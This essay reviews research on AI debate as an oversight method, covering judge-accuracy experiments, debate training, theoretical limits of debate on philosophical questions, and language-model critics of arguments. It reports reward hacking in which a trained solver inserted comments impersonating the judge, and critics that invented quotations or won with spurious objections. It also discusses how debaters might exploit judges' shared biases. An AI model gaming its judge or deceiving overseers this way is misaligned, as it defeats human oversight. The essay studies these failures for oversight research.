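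The three small models at the bottom of the table apparently did not follow the arguments closely. The researchers showed them each debate in both orders. Llama chose the true statement 83 percent of the time when the argument for it came first and 42 percent when it came second. Gemma chose it 68 and 27 percent of the time, respectively.

To imitate judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed some models to believe the false general claim. In this condition, debate slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 13 to 8 percent, and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4 to 20 percent. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if given strong enough reasons, and a model might have given one instruction more weight than the other.

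Some models then discussed the debate in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who were right abandoned their answer 25.8 percent of the time, while minority judges who were wrong switched to the correct answer 17.7 percent of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 percent. These differences could be chance, but they don't suggest that the truth had an advantage. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. In mixed panels of three, 18.7 percent abandoned the correct answer and 25.8 percent switched to it. This would make sense if copies of one model share blind spots. However, the members of the mixed panels also role-played different demographic profiles, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

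### Claims that people already have opinions about

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which people had much stronger views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim for three rounds, with relevant sources to cite, and the judges could ask them questions.

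Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates. Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven points, which is encouraging because debate would be much less useful if it helped only people who already trusted the experts. Over 448 consultancy sessions, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Mainstream judges fell from 63 to 56 percent, but sceptics rose from 59 to 64, so debate's advantage over consultancy is clear only for the mainstream group.

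Much of the damage in consultancy came from advisers who had to defend a false answer. When a judge was right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge was still right at the end only 49 percent of the time. Michael and colleagues deliberately designed consultancy as a worst case, but this makes debate look good by comparison, because someone who simply believes such a consultant will be right half the time, while someone who believes an adviser free to choose its own answer will be right as often as the adviser is. The judge's accuracy before the debate is usually a better baseline for deciding whether the debate is worth holding.

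### When does a critic help?

Elasky and colleagues used a fairer version of consultancy. One model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and then defended its answer. In debates, a critic also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the answer, judged whether the answer was correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend a claim it believed was false. The critic could agree with the proposer, so some debates had no losing side.

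The researchers scored the judges with a measure, macro-F1, that gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. They tried five pairings of debater and judge:

- With Claude Opus 4.6 as debater and Opus 4.5 as judge, debate beat consultancy by 15.7 points.
- With Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it won by 14.0 points.
- With two larger Qwen models, it won by 14.0 points, or 7.3 when the judge had simpler instructions.
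- With two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and with a smaller pair of Qwen models, it made no significant difference.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge became less careful once there was a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had checked the answer for itself in 82 percent of consultancy cases but only 31 percent of debate cases, where it mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead.

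Later rounds added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed 94 to 99 percent of the time with judges who saw the whole debate. On these tasks, nearly all the value of debate came from a single independent objection.

### Why are the results so mixed?

Judges seem to gain most when the debaters have relevant information that the judge lacks but is able to use. Debaters can quote from a story that the judge can't see, and Claude Opus 4.5 could give people facts about fusion that they had never heard. Models like Claude Sonnet 4 already had most of those facts, so they had less to gain as judges. Small models lacked more of them, but the order of the arguments swayed them too easily.

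Some judges may do better when AI advisers collaborate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement together. The weakest judge did 6.3 percent better on average with the collaborative format, but two stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

This explanation fits the results but hasn't been severely tested. The experiments differ in their questions, models and rules at the same time, and Carro and colleagues call their version of the explanation tentative because they didn't directly vary the gap between debater and judge. Elasky and colleagues base their condition, a better critic and a careful judge, on only five pairings, and in each pairing either both parts were present or both were absent.

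### Training systems to win

Except in some of the earlier work, the models in these experiments had not been trained to debate. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, and training could make debaters better at finding mistakes or better at fooling judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that its debate training made judges significantly more accurate, which earlier attempts had not done.

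*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results so far. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one condition, the model played only Alice, who writes a solution. In the debate condition, it also played Bob, who criticises the solution. Alice's reward rose with how often the judge accepted her answer, and Bob's rose with how often the judge rejected it. In these two conditions, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

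Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which researchers call reward hacking. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while her rewards kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is small, but it matters more that the accuracy lasted, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

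Bob did not become honest, though. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded more for objecting, and by late in training he rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not Alice was right. Limiting his critiques to 50 to 150 words stopped this but made subtle mistakes harder to explain. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob began inventing quotations, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply helped in that case. Elasky and colleagues may have found replies useless because their critics had not been trained to win and so bluffed less.

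Wells and others (2026) also found that training on debates made solutions more accurate, but their critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues contrast this with their own results, and point out that Wells's debaters could already solve most of their problems when training began, while their own model still had a lot to learn. Alice's answers can improve even while the true side loses more often. For example, a judge who accepts only 20 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones still gives her a reason to get the answer right. Acceptance by that judge would be fairly good evidence that a solution is correct, since correct solutions are accepted four times as often as wrong ones, but rejection would be only weak evidence that it is wrong.

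In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on the correct answers, and he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too erratic to learn from.

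## Why might truth lose its advantage on open-ended philosophical questions?

Most experiments on AI debate leave out philosophical questions, and the guarantees for the best debate protocols may not cover them either. Those guarantees hold only if the judge is right about the smallest sub-claims, both sides agree on how sub-claims combine, the argument doesn't depend on one fragile step, and the debate ends. A debate about a famous puzzle shows how philosophy can fail these conditions.

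### A debate about Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already predicted what you will do. If it predicted that you would take only the closed box, it put $1 million in that box. Otherwise it left the box empty.

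| | The guess was "closed box only" | The guess was "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose Alice argues that it is rational to take both boxes. She makes three claims:

1. Your choice can't change what is already in the closed box.
2. Whatever is in it, you get $1,000 more by taking both.
3. If your choice can't change the situation, and one option pays more in every possible situation, then that option is the rational one.

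Bob, who would take only the closed box, accepts the first two claims and disputes the third. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, he says, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. He thinks the rational choice is the one whose choosers get more on average.

Alice accepts Bob's arithmetic but has a counterexample to his principle. Suppose a gene causes both a love of tea and a heart disease, although tea itself is harmless. Tea drinkers die younger on average, but giving up tea for that reason would be silly. Bob replies that the predictor's guess depends on how you reason about the boxes, whereas nobody's genes depend on how they reason about tea.

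He then asks why people who take both boxes end up poorer if doing so is rational. Alice says that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that someone who takes both boxes was never going to find a million dollars in the closed one. They agree that anyone who could bind themselves before the guess to take only the closed box should do so. They still disagree about whether a rational person should take only the closed box after the guess, when the choice can no longer affect the money.

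By now Alice and Bob agree on all the facts, and the judge has to decide which principle seems more plausible. Further examples would only elicit more of the judge's intuitions. The debate has been useful because it has shown exactly where they disagree. Everyone can see which step is in dispute, but nobody can demonstrate whether it is flawed. This differs from an obfuscated argument, where nobody can find the flawed step.

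### Do the guarantees apply?

The protocols assume that the judge gets the last question right. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as a requirement separate from debate. Philosophers who know all the arguments about Newcomb's problem still disagree, so many of them must be wrong if there is a right answer. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues define "fuzzy tasks" as those that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Choosing between Alice's and Bob's principles seems to be a fuzzy task.

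The judge's reliability is also hard to measure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. We could estimate both rates for proofreading by planting misprints, but we have no agreed set of true and false principles of rational choice to test people on.

Alice's three claims are easy to combine because together they entail her conclusion. The examples she gives to support the third are harder to combine, since philosophers have no agreed rule for how much each should count. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Suppose a judge starts at 50 percent and thinks each of three examples doubles the odds in Alice's favour. If the examples are independent, the judge should end at 89 percent. If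 all three draw on the same feeling that the past is fixed, they may count as only one example, which would put the judge at 67 percent.

Many philosophical arguments are fragile because they need every premise. If an argument has ten independent premises and each is 95 percent likely, there is a 60 percent chance that all are true. If each is 93 percent likely, the chance is 48 percent. So a judge who is wrong by two percentage points about each premise could reach the opposite verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such arguments from their guarantee for honest debaters. Several independent arguments for the same conclusion give it stronger support, but philosophers who accept a conclusion tend to find all the arguments for it attractive, so it is hard to tell how independent they are.

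Debate organisers can always end a debate by limiting the number of rounds, but the guarantees also require it to reach questions that a person can settle within that limit. Alice and Bob soon reached a question that the judge can answer but may not be able to settle. If they can keep adding examples, the verdict may depend on when time runs out.

### When the most persuasive answer is wrong

Truth can lose a debate even if nobody lies and the judge reasons well. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show this with a mathematical model in which the world is a long list of features. The question is about a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on some of these features. Two debaters who know all the features each propose an answer, then take turns revealing one feature at a time. After each has had *N* turns, the judge uses Bayes' theorem to estimate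 the quantity, and the debater whose answer is closer to the estimate wins. The judge starts with correct probabilities but doesn't account for the fact that the debaters chose which features to reveal.

If the quantity depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal them all, so the most persuasive answer is the true one. But the most persuasive answer can be as wrong as possible if the quantity depends on one more feature.

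For example, suppose a claim is true only if 15 conditions all hold. All 15 do hold, but the judge gives each a 50 percent chance. Alice has ten turns, so she can confirm only ten conditions, and Bob spends his turns on irrelevant facts. The judge then gives the other five a 1 in 32 chance of all holding, or about 3 percent, and Bob wins by saying that the claim is false. A defender of a complicated philosophical theory may have the same problem against a critic who only has to leave doubts unresolved.

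Bob can also stall by mentioning a fact that would refute Alice's claim if not for a second fact. Alice then has to use a turn to reveal the second fact. If the solution takes four facts to explain, she needs four turns to answer one of his.

In some debates the judge's opinion swings back and forth. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of 20 switches are on. The judge thinks each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on, but all of them are. Each time a debater reveals that another switch is on, the judge becomes about 98 percent sure of the opposite answer. All 20 switches being on would be extremely unlikely if the judge's starting probabilities were right, but Kovařík and Carey point out that such failures could be normal with a biased judge. Someone new to Newcomb's problem may similarly find each example convincing until they hear the next one.

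They suggest checking whether the result depends on who speaks last, which doesn't require knowing the answer. Suppose the judge's final estimate is 80 percent if Alice speaks last and 40 percent if Bob does. At least one of those estimates must be wrong by 20 points or more. But passing this check doesn't show that the debate tracks the truth, because a strongly prejudiced judge would give the same verdict in either order.

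Debate does better in the model when every argument is independent evidence, because the order of the arguments then makes no difference. But the number of turns still matters. Suppose Alice has three arguments that each multiply the odds in her favour by 4, and Bob has 20 that each multiply the odds in his favour by 1.5. If they start at even odds and have three turns each, Alice finishes ahead by about 19 to 1. If the judge heard all 23 arguments, Bob would finish ahead by about 52 to 1. A short debate therefore favours a position with a few strong arguments over one with many weaker ones.

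Kovařík and Carey think it is probably critical to debate's success that debaters can make general claims and then have to stand by them, which this model doesn't allow. This requirement would help against someone who defends a principle in one case and drops it in the next, but Alice and Bob can both be consistent about the boxes.

### Errors that judges share

Random mistakes by judges tend to cancel out. If each of 101 independent judges has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if a common bias lowers each judge's chance to 40 percent, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time, and adding judges will make it right even less often.

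Judges can also be swayed by the same rhetorical tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that tricks such as jargon and extra length moved people's verdicts on detective stories 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

Systems that train against a judge will tend to find such weaknesses, so the judge's average accuracy may be a poor guide. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris and colleagues think a varied jury might reduce the danger, and that what matters is how judges do on the worst claims debaters could steer them towards. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* similarly argues that when AI systems do research, their mistakes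 will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a partial remedy. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Bob may therefore overrule the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to that fraction of all the questions people might face. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on people being right about any particular small set of questions.

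The case for taking both boxes would fail this demanding test. Bob could overrule the judge on Alice's third claim, a tiny fraction of all questions, and her argument would collapse. If they swapped roles, Alice could do the same to his principle. The rule prevents the judge from endorsing a mistake, but only by preventing a verdict for either side.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about decision theory, asked how anyone could measure the error rate when many of the questions have no accepted answers to check people's judgments against. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would help researchers estimate the rate. Otherwise, they could raise the allowance until it prevented useful work and then lower it slightly, an option he admitted "isn't amazing". More time might not help with Newcomb's problem, which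 experts have been discussing for over 50 years.

How often people are right also depends on which questions we count. They might be right on 98 percent of the questions they ordinarily face but wrong on most questions like Newcomb's problem, and trained debaters might steer them toward the second kind.

### Can debate show where a theory stops working?

In another online exchange in 2025, Dai worried that people easily accept bad philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. Academic philosophers, for example, confidently disagree with each other and seldom change their minds. Dai hopes humanity can still make philosophical progress if nobody interferes, but thinks the process is too fragile to withstand much pressure from systems trying to get a particular result. Formal theories don't reassure Dai either, because several that looked good at first turned out to be flawed.

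Irving answered that a flawed theory can still be useful, as Newton's physics is. Dai pointed out that it could be disastrous to build an AI system that answered every physics question with Newton's theory. Irving then suggested that debaters could argue that a question lies outside the range where the existing theory is reliable, and might not have to convince people of a better theory. Physicists knew at what speeds and sizes they had tested Newton's theory, and noticed its limits long before they had a replacement. Similarly, Alice and Bob might both convince a judge that existing theories of rational choice work well for deciding whether to buy insurance but don't settle what to do about the two boxes.

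This seems more promising than asking the judge to choose a principle. But as Irving acknowledged, an AI system might know the better theory and people still couldn't safely use its answers. That would be a serious problem if they needed those answers to keep up with less cautious competitors.

A philosophical theory's limits are harder to find than a physical theory's. Physicists used measurements to find where Newton's theory fails. Philosophers mostly judge that a theory works in some area because its results there match their intuitions, so it will seem reliable wherever everyone shares the same mistaken intuition. Kant and his readers would have considered the geometry of space one of the safest areas, but their intuition that space is Euclidean turned out to be wrong.

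A third participant thought that Dai was conflating two problems. The first is that some questions have a true answer that takes a lot of work to find. This is a problem for debate, but it also comes up in technical subjects, probably sooner than in philosophy. The second is that some questions have no true answer, so people have to weigh their intuitions and decide what they want. The commenter put ethics and decision theory in this second group, and thought that choosing a good way to deliberate about them was important but unrelated to making debate work. Dai replied that decision theory was much more confusing than the commenter suggested.

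If there is no fact about which choice is rational, truth can't give either side an advantage, and Alice winning the debate can't be evidence that she is right. The debate might still help people work out which kind of chooser they want to be. But philosophers also disagree about which questions have true answers, and a debate about that would probably also end in conflicting intuitions.

### Debates about moral questions

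Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested debate on questions without accepted answers. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four AI models each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped any question where rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145. The models then debated each other, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, judged the debates.

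All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. But when they had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments that the same debater had made for and against its own belief, GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant.

Neither finding shows that truth wins. A debater that believes something false would have the same advantage as one that believes the truth. The models' beliefs may also have made no difference to how well they argued. When both sides spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question about 84 percent of the time, whichever models were debating, which suggests that its own opinions mattered a lot. Suppose the judge shares the debater's belief on 80 percent of questions and sides with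 its own opinion 85 percent of the time, whatever the debaters say. Debaters arguing for their beliefs would then win 71 percent of the time.

The ratings measured qualities such as clarity, and an unsound argument can be very clear. Persuasiveness and rated quality favored opposite sides, so they can't both reliably show which side is right. The experiment can't determine whether either does, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the judge's accuracy.

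When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one of the pairings, a result that doesn't depend on knowing the correct answers. By Kovařík and Carey's check, those debates were probably not tracking the truth, if the questions had true answers.

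## Does surviving criticism by language models tell us anything?

A philosopher can now ask a language model, such as Claude or GPT, to look for flaws in an argument before anyone else has read it. Hundreds of copies can examine the argument in an afternoon, so arguments no longer have to go unread for lack of critics. But their verdicts are useful only to someone who knows how often the copies find real flaws, reject sound arguments, and all make the same mistake.

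### What to ask about a critic

Suppose a model rejects 60 percent of unsound arguments but also 30 percent of sound ones. Then 70 percent of sound arguments and 40 percent of unsound ones survive, so the likelihood ratio of survival is 0.7 ÷ 0.4, or 1.75. If an argument starts with a 30 percent chance of being sound, surviving the model's criticism raises that chance to 43 percent.

Five such critics are much more informative than one if their errors are independent. The ratio for surviving all five is 1.75^5, or about 16, which raises confidence to 88 percent. But if the five are copies of one model and always agree, the last four add nothing, and confidence stays at 43 percent.

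Real copies probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose all five give the same verdict on half of the arguments and judge the other half independently. About 43 percent of sound arguments and 21 percent of unsound ones then survive all five. The ratio is 2.1 and confidence rises to only 48 percent, which is much closer to the result for one critic than for five independent ones.

Using more harsh critics also makes it more likely that a sound argument will be rejected. With five independent critics, the chance that at least one will reject it is 83 percent. Learning that at least one of the five rejected an argument should therefore lower confidence that it is sound only from 30 to 26 percent.

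A critic's error rates can depend on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell well-designed machine-learning research proposals from weak ones, and in one comparison it uses experts' judgments as the right answers. With standard instructions, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older model, caught 5.4 percent of the weak proposals and approved all the good ones. When told to be aggressive, it caught 55.6 percent of the weak ones but approved 74.4 percent of the good ones.

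The likelihood ratio of survival was therefore about 1.06 with the first instructions and 1.7 with the second. The gentle critic's approval was almost no evidence of soundness, although its rare rejections were always right. The aggressive critic's approval was stronger evidence, but its rejections were less reliable. So "a language model found no flaw" is hard to interpret without knowing the model's instructions.

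### Can models tell good objections from bad ones?

These rates are hard to measure in philosophy because there is no agreed list of sound and unsound arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* by rating objections instead of conclusions. They think people who disagree about utilitarianism can still largely agree about how good a particular objection to it is.

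Their raters give each objection several scores, each from 0 to 1. *Centrality* is how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false, and *strength* is how far the objection refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives the damage to the whole position. For example, a product of 0.25 means someone who was certain of the position should become a quarter less confident. Raters also score the objection's correctness and clarity, among other things, and give it an overall score. Appeals to authority don't count, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" has a strength of 0 as an objection to dualism.

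One of the positions is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations could accept it. A better objection is that the second premise is partly a moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this one between 0.95 and 1.

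Opus 4 accepted a bad objection to an argument that has a different, serious problem. A test that recorded only whether Opus 4 rejected the argument would have counted this as a success.

To see how far experts agree, four people rated the same 52 objections and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, with instructions to change a rating only if the arguments persuaded them. On a measure that combines the different scores, their first ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their final ratings by 0.06 to 0.07. The ratings from GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from it by 0.17.

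Three large disagreements remained. One was over an objection to the claim that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. The objection is that it would be odd to call a person unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. One rater scored this objection 0.35, and the others scored it 0.70 or more. Raters with different intuitions will probably keep disagreeing about objections like this. The raters also knew each other and several worked together, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared blind spot.

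The dataset, now called LMCA, has since grown to 1,461 objections to 560 texts. Epoch AI reports each model's score as the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with tests of whether a model's opinions are logically consistent and of how well it reasons about decision theory. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest combined score, 73.6 out of an achievable score of about 91. The best LMCA scores were also well below 85, but Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach that ceiling in about a year.

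A high correlation would still not show how often a model accepts bad objections. Suppose experts score three objections 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and a model scores them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The correlation is perfect, but if a score above 0.5 means the objection succeeds, the experts accept one and the model accepts two. LMCA also tests models on objections that somebody has already found, so it doesn't measure how well they find objections themselves, which a critic has to do.

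### Fifty rounds of counterexamples

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one language model propose a counterexample to a definition and another revise the definition to deal with it, then repeated the process. They used 20 concepts and started from simple definitions, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend".

In the longest version, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95. According to ratings by Claude Opus 4.5, the definitions became slightly more accurate in the first two rounds and then stopped improving. The share of counterexamples it rated as valid fell from 48 percent at the start to 9 percent at the end.

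The definitions had stopped getting more accurate long before the end, so the fall in valid counterexamples is not good evidence that they had become harder to attack. The models were told not to just list exceptions, yet their definitions increasingly read like lists of special cases, much as Delta's monster-barring kept lengthening his definition of a polyhedron. A definition that survived the last twenty rounds had faced mostly bad objections, so its survival was very weak evidence that it was right.

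A model told to find a counterexample will also nearly always offer one, whether or not the definition has a flaw, so the counterexample is not much evidence of a flaw until somebody has judged it. Drucker and Mahowald checked how well Opus judged counterexamples by having five people trained in philosophy rate 60 of them from shorter runs, in which Opus had played both parts. On average the people accepted 32 percent of the counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60 percent.

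Opus disagreed with 108 of the 300 human ratings, and in 96 of those cases it accepted a counterexample that the rater rejected. These figures imply that Opus accepted 88 percent of the counterexamples that a rater considered valid, but also 47 percent of those the rater considered invalid. Opus was therefore much more reliable when it rejected a counterexample than when it accepted one. A human rater agreed with its rejections 90 percent of the time, but with its acceptances less than half the time.

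The people weren't always right, since any two of them agreed on only 57 to 78 percent of the counterexamples. Four of the five denied that children's make-believe without fixed rules is a game. Opus classified it as one, partly on the basis of ordinary usage, and may well have been right. But if the human verdicts are even roughly correct, most of the repairs in these runs dealt with problems that didn't exist.

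### Judging which research is worth doing

A model that is better at other tasks isn't necessarily a better judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. To build the test, they had researchers score proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score them again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

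Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77 percent of these preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent. Opus 5, which had the top score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, did about as well as chance. Almost all the models' scores were close enough to 50 percent to have come from guessing.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score could easily be ten points too high or too low, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Judging whether a proposal is worth pursuing also differs from judging whether an argument is sound. But both depend on weighing considerations that nobody can check against a known answer, and in this test the researchers agreed with each other clearly more often than the models agreed with them.

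### Flaws that experts had missed

AI critics have done far better in cryptography and mathematics. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. Its designers entered it in a US government competition for schemes safe from quantum computers, and it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in the field, then found a much better attack in about 60 hours.

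The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure that HAWK uses. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could find such a symmetry efficiently could use it in an attack, but they hadn't settled whether that was possible for HAWK. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but they would have to be twice as long to be as secure as people had thought.

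This discovery is also some evidence of how far copies of a model repeat each other's mistakes. One copy gave up on the key idea as infeasible, and another then found a way to make it work. But when Anthropic asked the model to improve the attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, the early runs all failed in the same way. The model took the cipher's survival as a reason to stop looking, writing that there was nothing easy to find because AES was the most studied cipher of its type. After a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though the full cipher remains unbroken.

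The Exponential Time Hypothesis had survived for much longer than HAWK. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to *n* variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. Trying every assignment takes up to 2^*n* attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi hypothesized that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, researchers had derived many other results that depended on the hypothesis being true.

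In October 2026 OpenAI's AI disproved the exponential time hypothesis by describing an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time is exponential in a quantity that grows more slowly than *n*, the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation that one of the company's models discovered.

People had believed hypotheses like this one partly because they had survived attempts to refute them. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note from two years earlier listing reasons people believed several similar conjectures. The first is that many people had looked for faster methods and failed, which the note calls "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting".

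How strongly that failure supported the hypothesis depends on what those people were trying. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. So programmers could have spent centuries failing to solve 3-SAT quickly on real computers even though the hypothesis was false, and their failures would have been no evidence that such a method didn't exist. Only theorists looking for methods that save time at unimaginable sizes had any chance of finding it.

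### Refutations that other people can check

People can check both of these refutations without trusting the model's judgment. Researchers can run the attack on HAWK and see whether it recovers the key, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers helped verify the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step. A person still has to check that the statement in Lean is the intended one, and Szeider confirmed that OpenAI's was.

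If people can reliably check every objection from the critic in the first example, they can reject its false refutations. Every sound argument then survives, and the likelihood ratio of survival rises from 1.75 to 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. With five independent critics, the ratio rises from 16 to about 98, and confidence in a surviving argument rises from 88 to 98 percent. A model that raises a hundred mistaken objections for every good one can still be an excellent critic if people can dismiss the mistaken ones quickly.

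Checking can be slow even in mathematics. The model took about a week to find its attack on the weakened AES, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Nobody can run the attack in practice. Philosophers can check an objection that shows that premises contradict each other, as Leo-II did with Gödel's, but they have no such way to check one that depends on how plausible a premise seems. So if a strong model or a group finds no flaw in an argument, that is better evidence about the argument's logic than about its disputed premises.

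We can't calculate a detection rate from the successes in cryptography either, because we would also need to know how many weaknesses the models missed. A benchmark called CryptanalysisBench comes closer to measuring one. According to The Hacker News, five models broke between 65 and 86 percent of its easier schemes, but philosophers have no comparable benchmark.

### Arguments chosen because they pass

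Any measured rate will also be misleading if authors choose arguments according to what the critic accepts. Suppose an author writes five versions of an argument, shows each to the critic from the first example and publishes one that passes. If the verdicts are independent, at least one version will pass 92 percent of the time when the argument is unsound and nearly 100 percent of the time when it is sound. The ratio of these rates falls from 1.75 to 1.08, and readers should be only 32 percent confident that the published argument is sound. Reporting only the panel that found nothing creates the same problem, but asking a model for another opinion is far easier than assembling a panel.

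An author may do this without meaning to deceive anyone. Someone who revises a paper until the model stops producing objections may have removed the flaws or just found a wording that doesn't trigger objections, and often can't tell which. Cooper and colleagues used a similar process on purpose to make their dataset harder. They generated many objections, had their best model judges rate them, and kept some that the judges rated differently from one another and some that the judges wrongly rated highly. Someone can therefore find bad arguments that the best judges rate highly by generating enough arguments and sorting them.

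One remedy is to have a second model, which the author has never consulted, judge the final version. Its verdict is still informative if it doesn't share the first model's blind spots. This works only once, because an author who revises in response to the second model starts selecting for its approval too.

### Planting flaws on purpose

Researchers could measure a model's error rates by planting flaws in good arguments. They might take 100 short arguments that nobody disputes, make a flawed copy of each, and mix the two sets together. In one copy a word might change its meaning halfway through, and in another a definition might lack a clause, as Gödel's definition of an essence did. The model's detection rate is the share of planted flaws it identifies. Only finding the actual flaw should count, or else mistakes like Opus 4's about Aunt Dahlia would be scored as successes. The model's rate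 of false refutations is the share of the original arguments it rejects. With 100 arguments of each kind, a measured detection rate of 60 percent would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

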